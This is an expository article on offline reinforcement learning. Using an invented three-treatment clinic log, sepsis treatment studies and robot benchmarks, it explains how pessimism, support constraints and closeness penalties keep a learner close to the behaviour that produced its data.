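# How Conservative Update Rules Lock In the Behavior of the System That Generated the Data

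## Learning from another system's decisions

A conservative update rule is a training rule that keeps a new decision-making system close to the behavior recorded in its training data. Developers use such rules when a system has to learn from decisions made by others, such as a hospital's prescriptions, a bank's loans, or an earlier language model's answers. These records show how the chosen actions turned out but almost nothing about the alternatives. Estimates for actions far from those in the record are therefore unreliable, so staying close to it is prudent. But the record also contains the earlier decision-maker's habits, and a system that stays close to it will tend to keep them, good or bad.

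Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that earn reward. In a clinic, the *state* is what the staff know about a patient, the *action* is the treatment they give, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result, say 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. The *value* of an action in a state is the average total reward from taking that action and then following a given policy. The *behavior policy*, or incumbent, is the policy that generated the data, which in this example is how the clinic's own doctors choose treatments.

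An *online* learner acts, observes the result and acts again, so it can try a treatment partly to find out how well it works. An *offline* learner gets a finished log and cannot add to it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) argues that most real problems are offline, because experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly. Hospital care is the standard example. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The state summarized 47 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results, in four-hour blocks. The physicians were the behavior policy, and the actions were 25 combinations of intravenous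 fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), with five dose levels of each. The reward was zero until the end of a patient's record, then positive if the patient had survived and negative if not.

### The treatment log

The difficulty is easier to see in a much smaller, invented log. A clinic sees one kind of patient and has three treatments. It has given A to 1,000 patients, B to four and C to one. Its choices did not depend on how ill the patients were, so the treatments' success rates can be compared fairly. The learner sees everything in the table except the true rates.

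| Treatment | Patients | Successes | Observed rate | True rate | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 60% | 99.5% |
| B | 4 | 3 | 75% | 80% | 0.4% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 100% | 30% | 0.1% |

The *support* of the behavior policy is the set of state-action pairs that it has a nonzero chance of producing. A pair is either in it or not. All three treatments are in the support, and a drug that the clinic never stocks is outside it. *Coverage* is a matter of degree: how well the data represent the actions that some particular policy would take. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a standard measure, the concentrability coefficient. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ(s, a) the share of the data that falls on the same pair. Then

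concentrability of the policy = the largest value of d(s, a) ÷ μ(s, a) over all pairs.

A lower coefficient means that the log covers the policy better. With a single state, a policy that always gives the same treatment has a coefficient of one divided by that treatment's share of the log, or 1.005 for A, about 251 for B and 1,005 for C. Dividing the 1,005 records by the coefficient gives the number of patients from whom the learner can learn about the policy, which is 1,000 for A, four for B and one for C. For a drug outside the support, the coefficient is infinite, and Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. An online learner can lower the coefficient by exploring, but an offline learner is limited to the coverage that the behavior policy provided.

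An action with a nonzero probability can still be missing from the log. If the clinic gives some treatment to one patient in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that a log of 1,000 patients contains no case of it. Statisticians call this problem a violation of *positivity*, the requirement that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving every treatment. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) separates theoretical violations, where the chance is zero and no amount of data helps, from practical ones, where a treatment happens to be missing from a particular dataset. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) adds near violations, where the probability is positive but so small that estimates become imprecise and unstable. B and C are near violations. A longer log from the same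 clinic would eventually fix them, but would not help with the drug that the clinic never stocks.

A behavior policy can therefore satisfy a support condition and still leave too little data on some actions. The strongest assumption that Yin and colleagues list for offline learning requires the behavior policy to produce every reachable state-action pair with positive probability. The clinic meets this assumption, but its log still holds only four patients on B.

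### Why the highest average picks the wrong treatment

The obvious way to use the log is to choose the treatment with the highest observed success rate. That rule picks C, whose rate is 100% because its only patient recovered. The clinic would then replace a treatment that works 60% of the time with one that works 30% of the time. This mistake doesn't require unusually bad luck, because C's patient had a 30% chance of recovering, and whenever that happens no other treatment can have a higher observed rate.

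*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* describes almost the same failure. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2 and dominates the data. The other actions give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the log has very few draws of each. Sooner or later, one of these rare actions gives 1 on its only draw and so has the highest average. The paper proves that for any log of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which the best action supplies over 90% of the data and the highest-average rule still loses nearly 0.3 in expectation, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the rule needs good data on every action it might choose, because one badly estimated action can mislead it, however well the log covers the rest.

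In that example the best action is the one with the most data, but in the clinic it is B, which only four patients received. Three successes out of four is weak evidence, because a treatment no better than A would do at least that well 48% of the time. Nobody can tell from the log alone whether B is a real improvement or another C, and a rule that penalizes actions with little data will avoid B for the same reason it avoids C.

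### Extrapolation error

With a single decision, the damage ends at one bad choice. Most treatment runs over many decisions, and there the mistake feeds on itself. To value a treatment given today, a learner has to know how the patient will fare later under the policy it is considering, and the log seldom contains that. The usual methods fill the gap with the learner's own current estimate. They train the value of action a in state s toward the target

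r + γ × (the highest estimated value of any action in the next state),

where r is the immediate reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it resembles ordinary regression except that the labels move, since they contain the learner's own predictions, and a wrong estimate of the future passes backward into the estimates for earlier decisions.

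The target takes a maximum, so it repeats the mistake with C at every step. Suppose that at a second visit ten treatments have one recorded patient each and a true success rate of 30%. The chance that at least one of them has a perfect record is 97%. The learner will then predict certain recovery for almost any patient who reaches the second visit, and it will count that prediction in favor of whichever first treatment led there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an "overestimation cascade". With a neural network, the problem extends to actions that have no records, because the network produces values for them too.

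Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the underlying fault *extrapolation error*, in which a learner assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs that are missing or rare in the data. The most obvious cause is missing data. The log may also misrepresent what follows an action, and training weights each pair by how often it occurs in the log rather than by how often the new policy would encounter it. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, showed how this error can accumulate. The error after one round of training is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the worst expected error at the next state from the previous round. If each round adds at most δ of new error, the bound rises toward δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ when γ is 0.99.

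The effect is large in experiments. Fujimoto and colleagues trained pairs of learners on a simulated hopping robot. Both learners in a pair used the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. When the team supplied a million steps from a trained expert, the learner soon began choosing actions that the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value, and it failed. Kumar and colleagues found that adding more expert data did not fix the problem on a simulated running robot. The learner's actual returns stayed negative while its estimated values were enormous.

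An online learner can correct an overrated action by trying it, getting a poor result and lowering the estimate. A clinic free to experiment, for example, would give C to a few more patients and see how they did. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) notes that offline learning lacks this self-correction. Long sequences are a problem even for a learner that only imitates and estimates no values. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the error bound for offline imitation grows with the square of the number of steps, even when every state in the log is labeled with the correct action. For a learner that can collect data along its own path, the bound grows only linearly. Offline, one mistake can lead to a state that the log does not contain, and the learner may keep making mistakes after that.

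In the sepsis records, Gottesman and colleagues found that the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Physicians nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the log held poor results for aggressive treatment and almost none for minimal treatment. With so little evidence against minimal treatment, the policies rated it higher. Thin data was only part of the problem, because severity affects both the treatment and the death rate. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found a similar bias against aggressive care and attributed it to this confounding. The invented log excludes confounding by assumption, but real logs may contain it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, cautions that conservative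 algorithms reduce extrapolation but cannot recover a causal effect that the data do not identify.

### Inheritance and lock-in

The common defense against extrapolation error is to stay close to the logged decisions, whether by lowering the estimated value of actions with little data, forbidding unfamiliar actions, or penalizing departures from the policy that made those decisions. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions, uses this approach in its simplest form, limiting recommendations to the intensity tiers that clinicians already used. This avoids guessing how an untried tier would affect patients, but the system will never recommend an untried tier even if it is better.

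The harm depends on whether this happens once or repeatedly. *Inheritance* is when a single update carries over the incumbent's behavior. A cautious system trained on the clinic's log keeps giving A because the log contains 1,000 records of it. *Lock-in* is when inherited behavior persists over repeated updates even though a better alternative exists and could be learned. If B's true rate were 50%, keeping A forever would be correct and would not count as lock-in. But B is better, and about 40 patients on B would usually be enough to tell an 80% treatment from a 60% one by the ordinary standards of a trial. At the clinic's present rate, it would take about 10,000 patients to get 40 on B, and if the updated system stops giving B, the clinic will never get them. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related danger, that support shrinks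 further during later training and good but underrepresented actions become harder to recover.

To evaluate any conservative update rule, we need to know which behaviors one update carries over from the system that generated the data, and which behaviors repeated updates lock in. Whether either is a flaw depends on the kind of behavior.

An offline learner can depart from a practice that is common but not universal in its data. Doctors treating septic shock often add vasopressin to norepinephrine once the norepinephrine dose is high enough. The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that in the records behind one reinforcement learning study, OVISS, doctors did so at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while the learned policy favored about 0.20. That difference does not establish that the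 usual practice is worse. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, advises caution because the mortality benefit in OVISS exceeded what randomized trials of such drugs would suggest. The pooled relative risk of death in those trials is 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, which is consistent with no effect.

A habit is *inferior* when an available alternative would yield more reward. When the clinic gives A instead of B, 20 fewer patients recover out of every 100.

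A habit is *unjust to a group* when it treats the group worse without good reason, and this need not reduce reward. Suppose the clinic has 100 doses of B for 200 patients, 100 from each of two neighborhoods, and everyone else gets A. Each drug works equally well in both neighborhoods, so the clinic can expect 140 recoveries whether one neighborhood gets every dose or the two share them equally. A learner that counts recoveries gains nothing by switching from the first arrangement to the second, and a rule that penalizes departures from the incumbent favors keeping the first. Which arrangement is fair depends on a standard that somebody has to choose; Zhao points out that equal treatment, equal opportunity, equal benefit and equal health require different policies. Over time an unequal allocation can come to look deserved, because a group that gets fewer resources shows less benefit in the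 records, which then seem to justify giving it less again.

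## Pessimism, support constraints and closeness penalties

Conservative update rules fall into three families. Pessimistic rules lower the estimated value of actions with little data, support constraints forbid actions that the behavior policy never or almost never took, and closeness penalties discourage departures from that policy. All three can keep the clinic on treatment A, but each would require a different change before the clinic could move to B.

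### Lower bounds on value

Pessimistic rules deliberately underestimate how well policies will perform, because overestimates do more damage than underestimates. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows that a learner's worst-case loss depends on the largest overestimate among all the policies it could choose, but on the underestimate of only one good policy. A single overestimate can lead the learner to choose a bad policy, while underestimates do little harm as long as the estimate for one good policy is roughly accurate.

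The simplest of them, the lower confidence bound (LCB), gives each action the score

observed average − L/√n,

where n is the number of records of that action and L sets the degree of caution. With L = 1, the treatment log gives these scores:

| Treatment | Observed rate | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.032 | 0.568 |
| B | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| C | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

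A wins. By a standard inequality, the chance that a treatment's true rate lies below its score is at most 14%.

No value of L makes the rule pick B. It picks C when L is below about 0.41 and A when L is above that. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* points out that LCB picks the option with the highest average when L is tiny, and the option the incumbent chose most often when L is huge. Only more data could get B picked. If the clinic keeps its present habits and B keeps succeeding 80% of the time, B overtakes A (at L = 1) once about 22 patients have received it, which takes about 5,500 patients in all.

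The constants in the proofs give much larger penalties. For problems with several kinds of patient, *Bridging* sets the penalty at √(2000 × log(2SA/δ)/n), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the allowed chance of error. If δ is one divided by the number of records, as in the paper's theorem, this formula would subtract more than 4 points from treatment A's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who used the formula unchanged would keep choosing the incumbent's favorite treatment for a very long time.

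*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), starts at the last decision and works backward. For each action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. It limits the result to between zero and the largest total reward still possible, then selects the action with the highest score. That score becomes the state's value in the calculation for the step before, so an action also scores lower if it leads to states with little data. When there are few enough states and actions to count, the penalty is a constant divided by √(n + 1), where n is the number of times the log contains that action in that state at that step.

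Online algorithms add the same term instead of subtracting it, as a bonus for exploring. Adding 1/√n to the observed rates would give C a score of 2, B 1.25 and A 0.632, so the clinic would try C next. Offline, uncertainty about C and B is a reason to avoid both.

### What the guarantee promises

Jiang and Xie give a short proof of why LCB works. Suppose every score really is a lower bound on the true value. The chosen action is then worth at least its own score, and its score is at least as high as that of any other action. Hence, for any comparison action,

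shortfall ≤ true value of the comparison − score of the comparison.

In the treatment log, the bound guarantees that the rule's choice is at most 0.032 worse than A and at most 0.55 worse than B. It is actually 0.2 worse than B. The guarantee is much weaker for treatments the clinic seldom used than for those it used often.

Theorists call this a guarantee under *single-policy coverage*, because only the comparison policy needs good coverage. If C is that policy's concentrability coefficient and N is the number of records, *Bridging* shows that LCB falls short of the best action by at most about √(C/N), ignoring constants and logarithms. C/N is one divided by the number of records of the best action, so the bound is about 0.03 when A is best and 0.5 when B is best. Jiang and Xie prove a similar result for long sequences and large state spaces. It holds against any comparison policy that the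 data cover, even if the best policy is missing from the log.

The highest-average rule requires good data on every option (*all-policy coverage*), which is often impossible to get. Jiang and Xie describe a problem in which each sequence of actions leads to a different state. With three treatments and ten visits, there are 59,049 sequences, and at least one sequence has a coefficient of 59,049 or more, whatever log the clinic collects.

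Jin and colleagues show that PEVI falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur. If actions have predictable effects, this bound depends only on how often the log contains each step of the best path. A clinic that mostly gave the wrong treatments can therefore still supply a useful log, provided it gave the right one often enough at each step.

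They also prove that for any learning algorithm, there is a problem and a dataset on which the expected shortfall is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best path. PEVI's shortfall is at most that same uncertainty times a factor that grows with the number of decisions and the number of features that describe a state and action. Up to that factor, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller shortfall from fixed data.

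For example, suppose B's true success rate is either 80% or 40%. Three successes in four patients would occur 41% of the time at the higher rate and 15% of the time at the lower one, so four records are not enough to tell which rate is true. A rule that picks A loses 0.2 if the rate is 80%, a rule that picks B loses 0.2 if it is 40%, and no calculation on four records can avoid both risks.

This optimality concerns the worst case, and another rule can do better on a particular problem. *Bridging* gives an example that favors imitation. If the incumbent takes the best action more than half the time, choosing its most frequent action has an error that shrinks exponentially as records accumulate, while the bound for LCB shrinks only as 1/√N. If the best action's share is below half, imitation can fail completely, while LCB keeps its rate. No single setting of L is optimal in both situations.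 The theorem of Jin and colleagues also requires that logged outcomes follow the same rules that the new policy will face, which confounded medical records may violate. It takes the dataset as given and does not consider the value of collecting a better one, so a clinic could make the best possible use of each log and still keep A forever.

### Conservative Q-Learning

Counting records works for three treatments but not for camera images or patients described by 47 measurements, where hardly any state occurs twice. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the count with a term in the training objective. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) fits values to the usual bootstrapped target. At the same time it pushes down the values of actions that the current policy favors and pushes up the values of actions in the log. Write π(a) for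 the new policy's probability of an action in some state and b(a) for the behavior policy's. After one round of training, the estimate is

target − α × (π(a)/b(a) − 1),

where α sets the strength. An action loses value if the new policy takes it more often than the incumbent did, and gains value if the new policy takes it less often.

The clinic gave B to 0.4% of its patients, so a policy that always gives B has a ratio of about 251 and a penalty of 250α. The penalty for always giving A is 0.005α. Even with the true success rates, the learner would give B to most patients only if α were below about 0.0008.

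Unlike the LCB penalty, CQL's penalty depends on B's share of the log and not on how many patients received B. If the log grew a thousandfold in the same proportions, to 4,000 patients on B, the LCB penalty would fall from 0.5 to 0.016, while CQL's would stay at 250α. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for a valid lower bound shrinks as data accumulate. A developer can therefore lower α, but the formula does not do so automatically, and in their own experiments with discrete actions they set α to fixed values. They also prove that CQL is equivalent to maximizing the estimated return minus a penalty for differing from the behavior policy. So although CQL is formulated as a pessimistic method, in practice it works much like a closeness penalty.

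### Support constraints

Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced to remedy extrapolation error, restricts the choice of actions directly. A generative model trained to imitate the log proposes actions that the incumbent might have taken in the current state. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small range, and BCQ picks the adjusted action that a value network rates highest. For problems with finitely many states and deterministic transitions, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the basic version does at least as well as the behavior policy from any state in the log. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapted BCQ to problems with a fixed set of actions and tested it on Atari games, with data from a single behavior policy. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that generated their data, and the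 new version of BCQ outperformed all of them.

BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), from the 2019 paper by Kumar and colleagues, aims at a looser restriction. It permits only policies for which

π(a) = 0 whenever b(a) < ε,

and leaves the learner free to choose any probabilities for the remaining actions. With ε at 1%, the clinic's learner may give only A, because B and C make up 0.4% and 0.1% of the log. No success rate, however high, would change that. Nor would a log a thousand times as long: with 4,000 patients on B and an 80% success rate, the evidence would be overwhelming and the rule would still exclude B.

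Lowering ε to 0.2% would admit B, exclude C and lead the learner to the right treatment, but only by luck. The two shares reflect how often the clinic used each drug, not how well it works. If the clinic had given C to four patients and B to one, the same threshold would have admitted C and excluded B.

Kumar and colleagues state the trade-off as a bound on the learner's final error. One term grows as the set of permitted policies widens, because the learner relies on values it cannot estimate well, and the other grows as the set narrows, because good policies fall outside it. They illustrate this with a small grid in which the goal is the bottom-left corner and the incumbent usually walks to the bottom-right, taking a few random steps. Without a constraint, errors spread from the rarely visited squares to the rest. Estimating values only for the incumbent's own behavior keeps the errors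 small but leads to the wrong corner. An intermediate constraint contains most errors and still lets the learner find the goal.

Nobody knows the incumbent's exact probabilities, so BEAR compares samples of the learner's actions with samples from the log and limits a statistical distance between them. This makes the boundary softer than in the formula. Kumar and colleagues consider BCQ's constraint too aggressive because it keeps the learner close to the incumbent's probabilities as well as within its set of actions. In their experiments, BCQ generally did not improve much on the incumbent, while BEAR improved on it with data from mediocre and even random policies.

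### Closeness penalties

A closeness penalty lets the learner take any action the incumbent might take, but charges it for changing how often. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under the new policy of ln(π(a)/b(a)). If v(a) is the value of an action, the learner maximizes

average value − λ × KL divergence,

where λ sets the price. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing. This means that v(a) − λ ln(π(a)/b(a)) is the same for every action, which gives

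π(a) = b(a) × exp(v(a)/λ) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy is the old one, reweighted by value. Kumar and colleagues use this solution, with λ = 1, in a variant of CQL, and developers of language models apply the same penalty with a reference model in place of the behavior policy.

Taking the ratio of two actions removes Z and shows when a rare action overtakes a common one. B overtakes A when

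λ < (v(B) − v(A)) ÷ ln(b(A)/b(B)).

With the true success rates, this is 0.2/ln(250), or about 0.036. The table gives the share of patients who would receive B if the learner knew those rates exactly.

| λ | Share receiving B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 18% |
| 0.036 | 51% |
| 0.02 | 99% |

The penalty never excludes B, but a large enough λ has nearly the same effect. If λ is above about 0.072, B could not overtake A even if it cured everyone, because the required advantage would be more than 0.4, the gap between A's cure rate and a perfect one. A drug that the clinic never stocks has b(a) = 0, so its probability stays at zero for every λ.

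Knowing the true rates matters a great deal here because the KL penalty doesn't depend on how reliable an estimate is. Given the observed rates and λ = 0.036, the learner would give C to 98% of patients based on one recovery. To give C to fewer patients than A, it needs a λ above 0.058. At that setting, a learner that later learned the true rates would give B to only about 11% of patients.

More data can correct the rates but, at a fixed λ, does not weaken the pull toward the incumbent. Buckman and colleagues prove a version of this for penalties based on total variation, the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one policy into another. Even with unlimited data, a learner with such a penalty may never reach the best policy, and if the penalty is strong enough, the learner only imitates the policy that collected the data. They tested this in a small gridworld, with up to 200,000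 samples from a policy that acted optimally half the time and at random otherwise. A rule that penalized uncertainty approached the optimum as the data grew, but one that penalized distance from the data-collecting policy did not.

The choice of distance also affects which habits persist. With a total-variation penalty of weight α, moving one patient in a hundred from A to B adds a penalty of 0.01α, however rare B was. A learner that knew the true rates would move everyone to B if α were below 0.2 and nobody if it were above. Under a KL penalty, the same move is penalized more the rarer B was.

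Buckman and colleagues argue that a closeness penalty is an uncertainty penalty with every uncertainty set to its largest possible value. A learner using a closeness penalty treats an estimate of B based on 4,000 well-documented cases like a guess. They concluded that uncertainty penalties are strictly better in principle, but that in 2020 nobody could compute useful uncertainties for neural networks. Closeness penalties need only a model of the incumbent or samples from it, which helps explain why developers use them.

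The families compare as follows:

| Rule | Never chooses | Makes costly | Do more data relax it? | Does a better value estimate relax it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based lower bound | Nothing by definition, though an action without records gets the lowest score | Actions with few records | Yes, the penalty shrinks as 1/√n | Only if it also reduces the uncertainty |
| CQL | Actions with no share of the log | Taking an action more often than the incumbent did | Only if the developer lowers α | Partly, because a larger advantage can outweigh the charge |
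| Support constraint | Actions below the threshold | Nothing above the threshold | No, unless the incumbent's habits change | No |
| KL penalty | Actions with zero probability | Rare actions, by the logarithm of their rarity | Not at a fixed λ | Partly, because a larger advantage can outweigh the charge |

A pessimistic learner keeps A because it lacks evidence about B. Under the other rules, a learner may keep A even when the evidence for B is conclusive. More records of B fix only the lack of evidence, and somebody has to keep prescribing B to produce them.

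### Caution without imitation

With a single decision and a log dominated by one treatment, a cautious learner can do little more than copy the incumbent. With several decisions, it can often do more, because it can combine the good part of one case with the good part of another.

Suppose two doctors each treat 100 patients over two visits. All patients look alike at each visit, and each point stands for a fixed improvement in health.

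| Doctor | First visit | Points | Second visit | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Early treatment | 1 | Short course | 0 | 1 |
| Doctor 2 | Late treatment | 0 | Long course | 1 | 1 |

Nobody in the log received early treatment and then a long course. Consider a pessimistic learner that subtracts a penalty of 1/√n from an option with n records. It starts at the second visit, where each option has 100 records and the penalty is therefore 0.1. The long course scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the short course scores 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which the cutoff raises to zero. At the first visit, early treatment scores 1 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.8 and late treatment scores 0 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The learner therefore chooses early treatment and a long course, and its patients gain 2 points, compared with 1 point for each doctor's patients.

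The other rules can do the same. Each option makes up half the records at its visit, so a 1% support constraint allows every option. With a KL penalty at λ = 1, the learner picks the better option 73% of the time at each visit and averages 1.46 points.

The result depends on what the state records. The learner assumes that a long course works equally well after early and late treatment, because the patients look alike at the second visit. If early treatment followed by a long course were harmful, the log would not show it. Adding the first treatment to the state would remove that risk, but the combination would then have no records, and a pessimistic learner would avoid it. More detailed states make the estimates safer but leave the learner fewer ways to combine parts of different patients' records. If both doctors always prescribed short courses, no rule could learn from their log that long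 ones were better.

Experiments support this, with exceptions. On simulated robots, Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with behavioral cloning, which imitates the log and ignores rewards. When the data mixed random and expert behavior, the hopping robot scored 110.5 with CQL and 10.1 with cloning. When all the data came from an expert, the scores were 109.9 and 109.0, so CQL stayed close to the incumbent when the incumbent was worth copying. Buckman and colleagues explain the difference using a log that contains a few expert cases among many random ones. Imitation gets worse as random cases are added, but a learner that penalizes uncertainty still behaves much like the expert. In Freeway, however, one of the four video games they tested, pessimism only hurt performance. Their pessimistic learner barely improved on imitation, while a learner without pessimism did nearly as well as possible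 on moderately random data.

### When the behavior policies disagree

Real logs usually come from many people or systems, and this variety gives a learner different pieces of behavior to combine. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, use the example of driving. Some drivers merge onto a highway well and others hesitate, but nearly everyone stops at a red light. A learner that did what the best driver does in each situation would outperform every driver in the data.

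A closeness penalty can prevent improvement because it ties the learner to the average of all the drivers, usually with equal strength in every situation. Suppose that at the merge 10% of drivers use a technique worth 0.1 more than the usual one. By the crossover formula, a KL penalty lets that technique become the favorite only if λ is below 0.1/ln(9), about 0.046. Suppose also that 1% of records at the red light show drivers going through, and that the learner mistakenly rates this 0.3 above stopping. Keeping that mistake from becoming the favorite requires a λ above 0.3/ln(99), about 0.065. No single λ meets both conditions, but a support constraint with a 5% threshold would allow the merging technique and forbid running the light.

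Singh and colleagues found this conflict in a simulated maze. Almost all the recorded moves in the narrow hallways led toward the goal, while those in the wide rooms went in many directions, most of them unhelpful. CQL and another common method, advantage-weighted regression, copied the aimless movement in the rooms and got stuck, even though the team had tuned each for its best performance. Less conservative learners hit the walls in the hallways. The team's own method reweights the log so that CQL penalizes unsupported actions but not rare good ones. It reached the goal 80% of the time.

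They also prove a limit on improvement. Let D(s) be the divergence between the new policy and the behavior policy in state s, and μ(s) that state's share of the data. For two states drawn from those the new policy visits, they take the average of

(√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)))².

This quantity is large when the new policy has to depart from the incumbent in some states and stay close to it in others. Even the best penalty strength may then give little improvement over the incumbent, or none that is reliably safe. When the quantity is small, closeness penalties can work well. It is small on the standard robot benchmarks, and Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why closeness penalties have beaten support constraints there. Good scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that closeness penalties will work on logs in which many people disagreed.

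With doses and other continuous actions, the average can be something nobody ever did. If half the doctors give 10 milligrams and half give 30, a penalty on squared distance from the recorded doses pulls the learner toward 20, which may be too much for one purpose and too little for the other. Chen, Liu and colleagues call this *constraint conflict* in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (2026). Their method gives more weight to recorded actions near the learner's current choice, discards those with little weight, and pulls the learner toward the weighted median of the rest. A learner at 12 milligrams would give about 99% of the weight to the 10-milligram doses and discard the 30-milligram ones. The method had the highest average score on five of nine robot tasks. It removes the pull toward the middle, but the weights depend on distance, not on how well each action worked, so a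 learner that starts near the worse dose needs accurate value estimates to move away from it.

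## When the data outweigh the reward

So far, the reward has been correct but hard to estimate for rare actions. On some logs, the reward hardly matters. A pessimistic learner trained on them can behave well even if every reward is deleted or has its sign reversed, because staying within the data is enough. The same tendency to stay within the data can also override a correct reward.

### Training on the wrong reward

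Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by training about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, CQL and IQL (implicit Q-learning) are popular with practitioners, and the decision transformer predicts actions from past data and a target return. Many of the tests used a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "halfcheetah", three simulated robots from the standard benchmark D4RL. Each robot has five datasets that differ in the quality of the behavior policy.

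The team trained each algorithm on the true reward and on three false ones: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They then scored every agent by the true reward, on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. These are ATAC's average scores over ten runs:

| Dataset | Behavior policy | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
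|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
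| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The medium dataset comes from a half-trained policy, the medium-replay dataset from the policies that preceded it in training, and the medium-expert dataset from a half-trained policy and an expert. On the hopper's medium dataset, an agent penalized for staying upright and moving forward scored 91.5, about twice the score of the policy that produced the data. Imitation cannot explain this result, because an agent trained to imitate the data scored only 53.3.

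The tuning method makes the results look somewhat better than they are. For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four degrees of pessimism and kept the one with the best true score. A developer who had only a false reward could not do this. On one hopper dataset, PSPI with random rewards averaged 101.1 in the two tuning runs but only 58.8 in the ten final ones. However, the decision transformer had no such tuning, and its score also barely depended on the reward. On the walker's medium data, it scored between 75.5 and 76.6 with all four rewards.

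The team also deleted the recorded falls of the hopper and walker before training on false rewards. When they did the same with the true reward, ATAC's score on the hopper's random data rose from 5.6 to 18.8. The deletion therefore accounted for most of the zero reward's apparent advantage over the true reward on that dataset. On the medium data, ATAC scored 88.1 with the true reward and the falls deleted, and it still did at least as well with the false rewards.

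### How staying in the data can replace a reward

A pessimistic learner prepares for the possibility that anything outside its log is very bad. Its safest plan is never to go there. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem:

maximize the reward in the log, subject to never leaving the support of the data.

They call the resulting tendency the *survival instinct*. It concerns the whole future and not only the next action, because an action that is common in the log can still lead to situations the log doesn't cover. An imitator chooses each action without accounting for where it leads, so it can end up in such situations.

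The example is a small grid with a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. Recording stopped early when an agent touched the lava and timed out when an agent wandered, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. PEVI, a pessimistic method that works backward from the last decision, reached the key with each of the three false rewards, while imitation failed.

To see why, suppose the learner plans 20 steps ahead, recordings time out after 10, and every step without a record counts as −1.

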